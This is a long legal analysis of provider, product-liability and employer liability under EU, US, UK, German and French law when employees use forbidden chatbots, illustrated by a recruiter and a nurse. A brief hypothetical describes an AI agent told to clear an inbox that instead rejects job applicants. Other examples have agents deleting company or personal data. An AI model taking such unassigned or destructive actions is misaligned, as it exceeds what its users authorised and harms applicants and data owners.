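Nobody disputes that a company can become a provider without modifying the underlying model. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a new purpose.

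Schnurr contrasts this with a company that licenses the same system as an assistant for all its staff. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons. He finds it "less clear" whether this makes the company a provider. He also warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, which would not fit the Act's proportionate approach. His paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, although the think tank that published the paper says its research is independent.

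The recruiter falls between these examples. She obtains a ranking, which is a clear high-risk use, as the company with the recruiting tool does, but she has built nothing, like the HR staff with the assistant.

Schwartmann and colleagues would treat her as the new provider because she defied her company's instructions. The Act's wording offers some support for this view, since Article 25(1)(c) includes deployers among those who can change a system's purpose and does not require a technical change. The view also closes a gap. Without it, a recruiter could use a general-purpose tool to obtain the same ranking that specialised software would produce, and nobody would have to test the system for bias.

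The employers' association BDA reaches a different result. It concludes that the high-risk rules apply when, for example, an HR department uses Google Gemini to compare and pre-sort CVs and cover letters. In its view, an employer that uses a general-purpose model in line with the model's purpose, but in a high-risk area, has the deployer's duties under Article 26. It says employers have the provider's duties only in exceptional cases. One such case is when an employer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, and the BDA does not explain why pre-sorting CVs with Gemini is not such a change.

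The BDA's solution is attractive to its members because a deployer's duties are much lighter than a provider's, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act unless the chatbot was already high-risk. Article 26 binds only deployers of high-risk systems, and every high-risk system should have a provider responsible for its compliance. The solution works if the developer's intended purpose already covers sorting CVs, which paragraph 12 presumes when the developer has not excluded it, but not if the developer has excluded recruitment effectively.

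In that case, a single prompt is probably better seen as misuse than as a modification of the intended purpose. Intended purpose is defined by the provider's materials, and a user who types a request does not change them. If every use for a high-risk task counted as a modification, the concept of foreseeable misuse would cover little in the areas where it matters most. The duties in Article 16 can also only be met by someone able to document and test a system, which a person with a browser and a consumer account cannot do.

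More organised use looks more like a change of purpose. A team leader might save the recruiter's prompt as a template and tell everyone to use it for each vacancy, or set up a custom assistant for ranking applicants. Someone in the company has then decided what the system is for, beyond a single task. Repetition is an imperfect test, however, because the recruiter's one prompt affected 200 people at once. Schnurr recommends that the Commission's guidance cover systems that gradually come to serve high-risk purposes through staff's everyday actions.

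### The recruiter's case on both branches

Suppose first that the developer's exclusion is clear and consistent with its marketing. If the prompt is only misuse, the chatbot remains an ordinary system and nobody has high-risk duties. If the prompt does change the chatbot's purpose, the new provider is probably the recruiter, because the company had forbidden the tool and had no part in the change. The company is more likely to be the provider if her team leader had approved the method, or if a court attributes everything she does at work to her employer.

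Neither of them could comply. Although the conformity assessment for a recruitment system does not require an outside body, it requires technical documentation that only the developer has, and the developer does not have to cooperate. In practice, Article 25(1)(c) would amount to a ban on ranking applicants with that chatbot, with the same maximum fines as Article 26. An employer that wants to rank applicants lawfully would have to buy a system intended for the purpose.

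Now suppose that the developer's terms exclude recruitment but its advertising promotes that use. On the Commission's interpretation, the chatbot was high-risk when the developer put it on the market. Its purpose already included recruitment, so the recruiter has not modified that purpose and Article 25(1)(c) does not apply. The developer is the provider of a high-risk system and has not met the requirements for one. Market surveillance authorities can order it to correct this and can fine it. The recruiter or her employer is a deployer with the duties in Article 26. The first of these is to follow the instructions for use, but the developer probably never wrote any for high-risk use.

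A developer might be exempt for a while, because Article 111(2) does not cover systems that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. But developers update their chatbots so often that few could rely on this exemption for long.

The table shows the legal position from December 2027. The last column concerns the applicant's right under Article 86, which exists only if the system is high-risk.

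| Developer's exclusion of recruitment | Effect of the prompt | Provider of a high-risk system | Duties under Article 26 | Right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and consistent | Misuse | Nobody | None | No |
| Clear and consistent | Changes the purpose | The recruiter or her employer | Whoever is the deployer | Yes |
| Missing, or contradicted by marketing | Within the intended purpose | The developer | Whoever is the deployer | Yes |

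The applicant is therefore worst off under the AI Act when the developer has drafted its exclusion of high-risk uses well and a court treats the prompt as misuse. He can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, which apply whether or not the system is classified as high-risk.

The nurse's prompt is less likely to have any of these effects, because Annex III does not list dose calculations. Her chatbot could be high-risk only as a regulated product, if its intended purpose made it a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. Paragraph 12 is one of the general principles for both routes, so a developer that promoted its chatbot to hospitals for calculating doses could make it high-risk in this way. Without such promotion, the nurse has probably only misused a chatbot that is not high-risk.

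Neither branch deals well with agents that begin high-risk work nobody assigned to them, which Schnurr points out may happen when an agent has access to an organisation's systems. For example, an employee might ask an agent to clear a full inbox, and the agent might sort the job applications it finds there and reject the weakest. The developer may have excluded recruitment, and the employee never chose it as a purpose, so it is hard to identify anyone who modified the purpose. The draft guidelines treat the linked actions of agents as a single system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, but that does not help when nobody intended the purpose.

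### Duties that stay with the model's developer

When a change of purpose makes a chatbot high-risk, Article 25(2) releases the developer only from its role as provider of that specific AI system. A company that also provides the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, keeps its duties for the model however a recruiter or nurse uses the chatbot.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build the model into their own systems about its capabilities and limitations, have a policy on complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The duty to inform companies would probably not help a recruiter who became a provider through a prompt, because she used a finished chatbot and did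 not build anything on the model.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Systemic risks are large-scale, so a biased ranking at one company would not qualify, but the same bias repeated by thousands of employers might, since the definition includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale.

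Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code's section on safety requires them to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. According to the European Parliament, following the code does not create a presumption of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard would, and the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

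The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose this fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which is not required for fines on deployers.

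The Commission's AI Office also supervises AI systems whose developer provides the underlying model. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to draft procedural rules for such cases. If the recruiter's chatbot was high-risk because of how its developer marketed it, the AI Office could act against the developer. If the recruiter or her employer has become the provider, the case would probably go to a national authority, because the system and the model then have different providers.

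## What product liability makes the developer pay for

The AI Act offers the injured patient very little if the nurse's chatbot is not high-risk, but product liability does not depend on that classification. The patient can claim compensation from the developer if a defect in the chatbot caused the injury, without having to show that the developer was careless. The job applicant has no such claim, because product liability covers only certain kinds of harm.

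The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day covered by neither directive. Member states may not give victims more or less protection than the directive provides, unless it expressly allows them to. Victims can still bring contract or fault claims under national law, but the Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

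### Software is a product, but information is not

Under recital 13 of the EU's product liability directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Using a free account does not rule out liability, because the directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. Free and open-source software is excluded only if it is developed or supplied non-commercially.

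When one company builds a chatbot on another company's model, the model is a component. If a defect in the model makes the chatbot defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative are liable as well, so a hospital patient in Lyon or Graz has a defendant inside the EU even if the developer is in California.

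Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and a developer could argue that a wrong dose is information. The Court of Justice decided a similar point under the old directive in 2021. A column in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that a newspaper containing bad advice is not a defective product.

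The comparison between the newspaper and a chatbot is weak because the newspaper only printed words that a person had written, whereas the chatbot's software produced the wrong answer itself. Recital 13 of the new directive refers to software's capacity to cause damage "through its execution", and recital 17 treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system. The developer's argument would be stronger if the chatbot had accurately quoted a website that gave the wrong dose. No court has yet applied the directive to either situation.

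### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. The test is what the general public is entitled to expect, so it does not matter that this nurse trusted chatbots more than most people do. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, its design and instructions, its ability to keep learning, the needs of its intended users, and its "reasonably foreseeable use".

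The Commission's original 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to foreseeable "use and misuse". The final article mentions only use. Developers may argue that the legislature narrowed the test, but recital 31 restores most of the misuse by including any that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine. A tired nurse who asks a chatbot to do a sum she could do herself is in a similar position.

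Product liability covers foreseeable uses, which is broader than the AI Act's concept of intended purpose. A developer can keep its chatbot out of the high-risk category by clearly excluding medical uses, but may still have to compensate a patient because it should have expected nurses to use the chatbot anyway.

Warnings count as part of the product's presentation, but under recital 31 a manufacturer cannot make an otherwise defective product safe by attaching a warning, or avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A line under the text box saying the chatbot can make mistakes is unlikely to be enough for a product that regularly miscalculates doses. A specific warning that appears when someone asks about a dose would help the developer more, particularly if the chatbot also showed its working and asked the user to have a colleague check it.

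Under Article 7(3) of the directive, a chatbot is not defective merely because a competitor's is safer or because the developer later released a better version.

### Why the employer's ban does not protect the developer

Article 11 lists the defences open to a manufacturer, and lack of the employer's authorisation is not one of them. A hospital's ban on a chatbot is an instruction to its staff and does not change the chatbot's design or what the public is entitled to expect of it. The developer will usually not have known about the ban.

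The ban could matter indirectly if it made the use unforeseeable. A developer will find that hard to argue about unauthorised use in general, because a third or more of professionals have admitted to it in surveys. But those surveys mostly covered office work, so the developer might still argue that it could not foresee nurses calculating injections with its chatbot, although its own usage data could contradict this.

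Developers have a better argument in recital 46, which concerns the presumption of a defect after an obvious malfunction. Under that recital, foreseeable use beyond the intended or ordinary use must result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The nurse breaches her employment duties by breaking a hospital rule, but that alone hardly makes her behaviour unlawful towards the patient or the developer. This would be less clear if she had also entered the patient's medical record into the AI tool in breach of data protection law. Even then, "lawful" appears only in a recital on one presumption, and the patient could prove the defect another way.

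The developer will also want to blame the nurse for not checking the answer. Article 13 treats the fault of a third party very differently from the fault of the victim:

- If a defect and the conduct of a third party together cause the damage, the developer still owes the victim the full amount.
- If the victim's own fault contributed, the court may reduce the compensation or refuse it altogether. The same applies to the fault of anyone for whom the victim is responsible.

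Suppose the patient's loss is €200,000 and a court considers the nurse and the hospital 60% to blame. The developer still owes the patient €200,000. If the patient had asked the chatbot himself, injected the drug at home and been 60% to blame, he might receive only €80,000. An employee who is injured after following a chatbot's advice could also have her compensation reduced, because she is both the careless user and the victim.

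The line is less clear for damage to property under German law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (February 2026), a federal government bill, treats the fault of whoever has physical control of the property as the fault of its injured owner. If a customer leaves a private laptop with a repair shop and a technician there uses a forbidden AI agent that damages it, the technician's carelessness could reduce the customer's claim against the developer. But the bill's next sentence repeats that the conduct of third parties does not reduce liability, so courts will have to reconcile the two provisions.

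Article 13 protects only the victim. After paying, the developer may have a claim under national law to recover money from the hospital or the nurse. Under the German bill, each party's share depends mainly on who predominantly caused the damage. In the example, the developer might recover up to €120,000, and the hospital's ban, training and supervision could then matter.

A hospital that compensates the patient first cannot use Article 14 to recover the money from the developer. That article gives a right of recourse only to economic operators, such as manufacturers and importers, and a hospital that merely used a chatbot is not one. The hospital would have to rely on national law or take over the patient's claim, which Article 5 allows where national law or a contract transfers the claim. An insurer that has paid the patient's medical bills may also be able to take over the claim.

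### The nurse's case

The patient must prove that the chatbot was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. He first has to find out that the nurse used a chatbot. The wrong answer may exist only in her account and on the developer's servers. Asking the same question again proves little, because a chatbot can answer differently each time and the developer may have replaced the model since.

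Once he has sued, Article 9 can help him get evidence from the developer. If he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The developer may also have to compile new documents from existing records, such as a summary of how often the version in question failed at dose calculations. The court can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable way, and it can protect trade secrets. This is a considerable change for most of continental Europe. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Belgian government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

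The directive's disclosure rules leave two gaps. They do not cover third parties, so if the patient sues only the developer, national law determines whether the hospital and the nurse must disclose evidence. The developer also cannot disclose a conversation it has deleted. Recital 46 allows a court to presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging required by law. But the AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and the nurse's chatbot is probably not one.

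Article 10 presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

If it had promoted its chatbot to hospitals for calculating doses without meeting the rules for medical devices, the patient's easiest route would be to show that the developer had breached a safety requirement. Without such promotion, he could argue that the chatbot obviously malfunctioned, like the exploding glass bottle in the recital's example. A pocket calculator that gave 5 for 5 divided by 10 would also be obviously malfunctioning. But the developer will reply that its chatbot predicts text, that everyone knows such systems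 sometimes err, and that an occasional wrong answer is therefore no malfunction.

The patient would then rely on Article 10(4), which requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult, in particular for technical reasons, and the patient shows that they are likely. He does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on national variations.

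It is unsettled whether a single wrong answer can make a chatbot defective. A bottle that explodes is defective even if the factory's other million bottles are sound. But everyone who uses the same version of a hosted chatbot receives the same software, so there is no faulty copy, and the wrong answer may be a rare result of a design that usually works. It seems more sensible to judge the design by how often it makes dangerous errors, how serious they are, and how easily the developer could have prevented them. Sending every calculation to an ordinary calculator program is an easy precaution. A developer that advertises its model's mathematical ability will find it hard to argue that users should not have relied on it for division.

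If the court finds a defect, causation should be relatively easy to prove. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes the causal link when the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, as a tenfold overdose is with a tenfold error. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the nurse misread a correct answer or would have given the wrong dose anyway. Showing that she failed to check the answer would not be enough, because the wrong answer still contributed to the injury.

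The developer can use few of the defences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market, but not if the defect is due to software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. The developer of a hosted chatbot controls all of these. The developer can argue that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Arithmetic errors by language models are too well known for this to be convincing, but it might work for a new kind of failure in an agent. This defence also depends on the country. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

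Article 15 bars the developer from excluding or limiting its liability to the patient through its terms of use or any other contract, and national law may not cap the amount. The patient has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The claim normally expires ten years after the product was placed on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

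### Why the recruiter's case fails

The applicant whom the chatbot ranked lower because of his name was wronged, but Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under Recital 24, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data, such as the salary the applicant would have earned. The patient, by contrast, can claim lost earnings because they result from his injury.

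The applicant might have a claim if the rejection had made him ill. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so diagnosed depression could qualify, but distress would not. He would still have to show that a biased ranking makes a chatbot unsafe and that the ranking caused his illness. The directive's concept of safety was not designed for such cases, and discrimination law offers him a much more direct claim.

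The company cannot claim either, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It therefore cannot recover damages it has paid to the applicant, a fine, or the cost of repeating the recruitment. Samsung would have had no claim under the directive for its leaked source code, even if a defect in the chatbot had caused the leak.

The table applies these limits to losses that unauthorised use could cause, assuming that a defect in the tool caused them.

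| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury, and the income lost because of it | Yes |
| An applicant's lost chance of a job | No, pure economic loss |
| Unequal treatment because of ethnic origin | No, discrimination |
| Applicants' CVs become public | No, a privacy infringement |
| An agent deletes the company's customer database | No, the company is not a natural person and uses the data professionally |
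| An agent deletes an employee's family photos from a laptop she also uses for work | Yes, if the photos have a cost to restore or other loss that counts |
| An agent corrupts a freelancer's address book, used for friends and clients | No, any professional use of the data excludes it |
| An agent's faulty command ruins the freelancer's own laptop, used for work and at home | Yes |

Under the directive, property loses its protection only if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, but data, oddly, loses it with any professional use (see the last two rows). The practical reason given in Recital 22 is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The data rule excludes most of the damage an AI agent is likely to do at work, since an agent is more likely to delete files than to break a machine.

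The directive therefore gives developers a financial reason to prevent wrong doses, but hardly any to prevent biased rankings. The pressure to prevent those has to come from the AI Act, data protection law and discrimination law.

### Where the new rules apply in December 2026

A patient cannot use a directive against a private company until it becomes national law, and many member states were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found in a survey that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress.

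Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament adopted the law in October, and the law applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The patient may go without the new presumptions and disclosure rules for a time, but may have a claim against the state for the delay. The old directive did not mention software, and according to recital 3 of the new one, the meaning of "product" had become uncertain.

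### When a constantly updated model reaches the market

Whether the old or new rules apply depends on when the developer placed the product on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. That date is much harder to establish for a chatbot than for a syringe, because a chatbot that opened to the public in 2023 may have run on a dozen different models since.

A developer could argue that the chatbot is a single product that it placed on the market in 2023. All later versions would then remain under the old rules, and the claim would normally expire in 2033. This interpretation would exempt the best-known AI products from a directive that the EU revised partly because of AI, so a court is unlikely to accept it without limits.

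Article 17 and recital 58 distinguish ordinary updates from substantial modifications, and only substantial modifications start a new ten-year period. This counts against treating every update as a new product. Under recital 40, a product that is substantially modified by an update or continuous learning counts as made available at the time of the change. A chatbot therefore probably comes under the new rules with its first substantial modification after 8 December 2026.

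Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must change the hazard or increase the risk. A new feature that lets a chatbot act in other programs could well meet both. It is less certain that replacing the model with a more capable one would, because the developer may have planned for this and may claim that the new model is safer. It would be odd if a developer could keep a product under the old law for years by relying on a vague risk assessment from 2023 that listed "regular improvements".

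A court could avoid some of this by treating a newly released model as a separate product, especially if it has its own name and users can select it. Under EU product law, the relevant date is normally when each individual item reached the market, not when the manufacturer launched the type. Hosted software has no individual items, but a version is the closest equivalent. If the nurse used a model that the developer released in March 2027, the patient would then have a good case for applying the new rules. If she used one that had not changed since October 2026, the old rules would probably apply.

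Once the new rules apply, constant updating puts the developer at a disadvantage. The court can assess safety as of when the product left the manufacturer's control, and under Article 4 that control continues for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A hosted chatbot therefore stays under the developer's control while it is in service. The developer must meet the safety expectations that applied when the nurse asked her question, rather than those at launch.

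### Custom instructions and connected tools

Employees often adapt the tools they use by writing standing instructions, uploading reference documents, or connecting an agent to their email and calendar. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. An employee or employer who adapted a chatbot could therefore, in theory, become strictly liable.

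Custom instructions will rarely be enough. If the nurse has told the chatbot to reply with only a number, she has increased the risk by removing the explanation that might have revealed the error. But the developer provided the field for such instructions, and its risk assessment should have considered that people would ask for short answers. The developer has also arguably consented to changes made through its own feature, which would mean they are not outside its control.

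Connecting tools can create a new hazard. An agent that sends a dose to an infusion pump is more dangerous than a chatbot that only suggests one. It is arguable whether the developer consented to that connection. Under Recital 18, a developer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. A developer that offers a ready-made connector for a hospital's medication system has probably consented. A developer whose agent can operate any program on the computer has done less to indicate consent, and the person who set up the connection is more exposed to liability.

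Someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they then supply it or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity. A nurse who uses her own modified chatbot does not supply it to anyone. Putting into service normally means the first use of a product that was not on the market before. Since recital 39 regards a substantially modified product as new, her first use of it at work might qualify, but the commercial activity is the hospital's, not hers. It seems wrong to make an employee personally liable without fault on such a weak basis.

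The hospital is more plausibly a manufacturer if a ward manager builds an assistant for calculating doses and shares it with the whole ward. It may not matter that the hospital's IT department never approved the assistant, although the hospital could argue that it put nothing into service itself. The hospital would not be liable as a manufacturer if it proved that the defect related to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. If the underlying model cannot divide reliably, that defence should succeed, and the original developer remains liable for the model.

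### How US law compares

American product liability is mainly state law. In most states a manufacturer must allow for foreseeable misuse, but unforeseeable misuse can defeat a claim. Michigan's statute, for example, excludes liability for misuse unless it was reasonably foreseeable, and the judge decides both whether there was misuse and whether it was foreseeable. As in the EU, an employer's ban does not decide the claim, but it can be evidence of what the developer could expect.

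To prove a defective design, claimants in many states must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The patient would need an expert to explain, for instance, that the chatbot could have used a calculator program. Many states have also limited or abolished the rule that each defendant owes the full amount, so a developer that was 40% to blame for a loss of $200,000 might owe only $80,000. The patient would have to seek the rest from the hospital and would bear whatever he could not recover.

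American courts are also still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In 1991, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. The court suggested that it might extend to software that fails to produce the result it was designed for. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims over a companion chatbot to proceed after a teenage user's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts. The nurse's patient would have to argue that the wrong dose was a failure of the chatbot's design.

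The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. If an employee defied a usage policy, the employer could therefore face arguments about whether that was intentional misuse and whether it counted as the employer's own.

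Under the proposed federal Act, individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years, including over harm that occurred before the Act was passed, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. The Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

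The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Two newer proposals are narrower or less developed. A bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties such as the nurse's patient to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

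## When an employer is liable for what its staff did with a forbidden tool

The injured patient may find it easier to sue the hospital than the developer, because he knows which hospital treated him and does not have to prove anything about the software. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, such as carelessly giving ten times the prescribed dose. The employer will then argue that an employee who used a forbidden tool was not acting in the course of their work.

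### The employer's business and private ventures

American courts often rely on restatements, which are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under § 7.07 of its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or do something else subject to the employer's control. They act outside that scope when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The Arizona Supreme Court used much the same test in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*, a 2012 case about an employee who drove negligently during a work trip.

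The word "any" matters for unauthorised AI use because staff usually have mixed motives. The recruiter may have used the chatbot mainly to get home earlier, but it is enough that she also meant to fill the vacancy.

Under English law, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong if it was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that a court can fairly and properly treat it as done in the ordinary course of employment. The leading recent decision is the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, bore a grudge over a verbal warning. When Morrisons gave him payroll data on about 126,000 employees to pass to its external auditors, he secretly kept a copy and later published the details of nearly 99,000 of them online. More than 9,000 current and former employees sued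 Morrisons.

Two lower courts found Morrisons liable, partly because an unbroken chain of events led from Skelton's task to the leak. The Supreme Court disagreed. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity, but opportunity alone does not make an employer liable, and he was pursuing a personal vendetta against Morrisons.

Suppose a payroll clerk pastes the same file into a forbidden chatbot to find an error in a formula. Like Skelton, she sends the data somewhere it should not go, but she does it to finish the payroll. If her upload wrongs the people in the file, her employer is probably liable, although Morrisons was not liable for what Skelton did.

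An employee can also act outside the scope of employment while doing the kind of work the employer hired them for. The Supreme Court cited a 1982 decision in which an employer was not liable for the negligence of a valuer who carried out valuations without its authority and not on its behalf. An employee who uses a chatbot at work to prepare tax returns for private clients is in a similar position.

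### A forbidden task and a forbidden way of doing it

Under English law, an employee's disobedience has never been enough to free the employer from liability. In a passage the Supreme Court adopted, Lord Nicholls called it "a fact of life" that employees sometimes exceed their authority or defy express instructions. He thought it fairer for the business to bear the resulting losses than to leave victims with a claim of doubtful value against the employee.

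The distinction courts draw goes back to *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862). The company had given its drivers a card forbidding them to race with or obstruct other buses, but one driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus and caused an accident. The company was liable because he was acting in the course of his service and for its purposes. One judge contrasted this with a footman who decides to drive his master's coach. The footman may believe he is helping, but driving is not part of his job.

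An employer therefore remains liable when staff break a rule about how to do their job, but may not be liable when they break a rule that limits what the job covers. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had forbidden its milkmen to let children help on their rounds. One milkman let a boy help anyway, and the boy was injured on the milk float. The Court of Appeal, with one judge dissenting, found the dairy liable because the boy was helping to deliver milk and collect empty bottles, which was the milkman's job. Earlier courts had ruled for employers whose drivers gave forbidden lifts, but those passengers had not been helping with the work.

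Two cases about forbidden driving show how fine the distinction can be. In *London County Council v Cattermoles Garages Ltd* (1953), a garage hand without a licence drove a vehicle despite an express ban. His employer was liable because moving vehicles by hand was part of his job. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus conductor drove a bus a short distance in a garage and crushed a colleague between two buses. The employer was not liable because the ban defined the limits of the conductor's job. According to the judgment on BAILII, the employer had told the conductor many times that he must not drive in any circumstances.

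A ban on chatbots, like the card in *Limpus*, usually restricts how staff do their work, not what work they are assigned. The recruiter's job is to select applicants and the nurse's job includes working out doses, so each did assigned work in a forbidden way. An employer could try to define the recruiter's job more narrowly, as "selecting applicants without AI", but the bus company could equally have defined its driver's job as "driving without racing". If such definitions worked, employers would soon reword job descriptions to escape liability.

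The footman is still relevant, because chatbots make it easy for staff to attempt work that is not theirs. If a hospital receptionist asks a chatbot whether a caller can safely combine two medicines and passes on the answer, her giving medical advice matters more than her use of the tool. Her employer has a better defence than the nurse's employer, especially if it had repeatedly told receptionists to refer such questions to a nurse. It could still lose, because the caller rang the hospital and answering callers is her job.

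### Germany and France

German law separates tort claims from contract claims. In tort, section 831 of the Civil Code (in English in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*) requires anyone who uses another person to perform a task to compensate third parties for damage that person unlawfully causes while performing it. But an employer is not liable if it took reasonable care in selecting the employee and, where the work required it, in managing the business and providing equipment. Nor is it liable if the damage would have occurred even with such care.

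A ban can therefore help a German employer, although it could not help the London bus company. The hospital would want to show that it hired a qualified nurse, explained the ban to her, checked that staff observed it, and gave them an approved way to calculate doses. A German court decision, in a translation published by the University of Texas School of Law, confirms that businesses of any size can use this defence, so it is open to a large hospital group.

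An employer's care in choosing and supervising its staff is no defence to a claim in contract. Section 278 of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* (University of Texas School of Law) makes a party to a contract liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract, as if the fault were its own. The patient normally has a contract for treatment, so the hospital is liable for the nurse's fault however good the training was. The hospital cannot exclude this liability in its standard terms, because section 309 invalidates terms that exclude liability for negligent injury to life, body or health.

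Section 278 matters even more when the loss is purely financial, because the main tort provision, section 823(1), protects life, health, property and similar rights but not money as such. If an employee of a tax adviser uses a forbidden chatbot to prepare a client's return and the client overpays tax, the client can recover from the firm under their contract. Someone who loses money but has no contract with the firm has a much weaker claim.

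French law is harder on employers. *Droit des obligations II*, teaching materials by Brena and Dercourt, reproduces a 2004 ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. To escape liability, the employer must prove all three of the following: the employee acted outside the functions of the job, without authorisation, and for purposes unrelated to those functions. A ban on chatbots at most helps prove the lack of authorisation, since the nurse and the recruiter were doing their jobs for the usual purposes.

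French courts have applied the rule even to fraud. In a 2014 case summarised in the Cour d'appel's *Abus de confiance commis par le préposé d'une compagnie d'assurance* (2018), an insurance company's employee had misappropriated clients' money. The insurer argued that he had acted outside his functions, but it lost because he had met the clients while presenting its life insurance products, always introduced himself as its representative, and had them fill in a form the insurer had produced. Since even this fraud did not release the employer from liability, an employee's breach of an IT policy to get through her work will not do so either.

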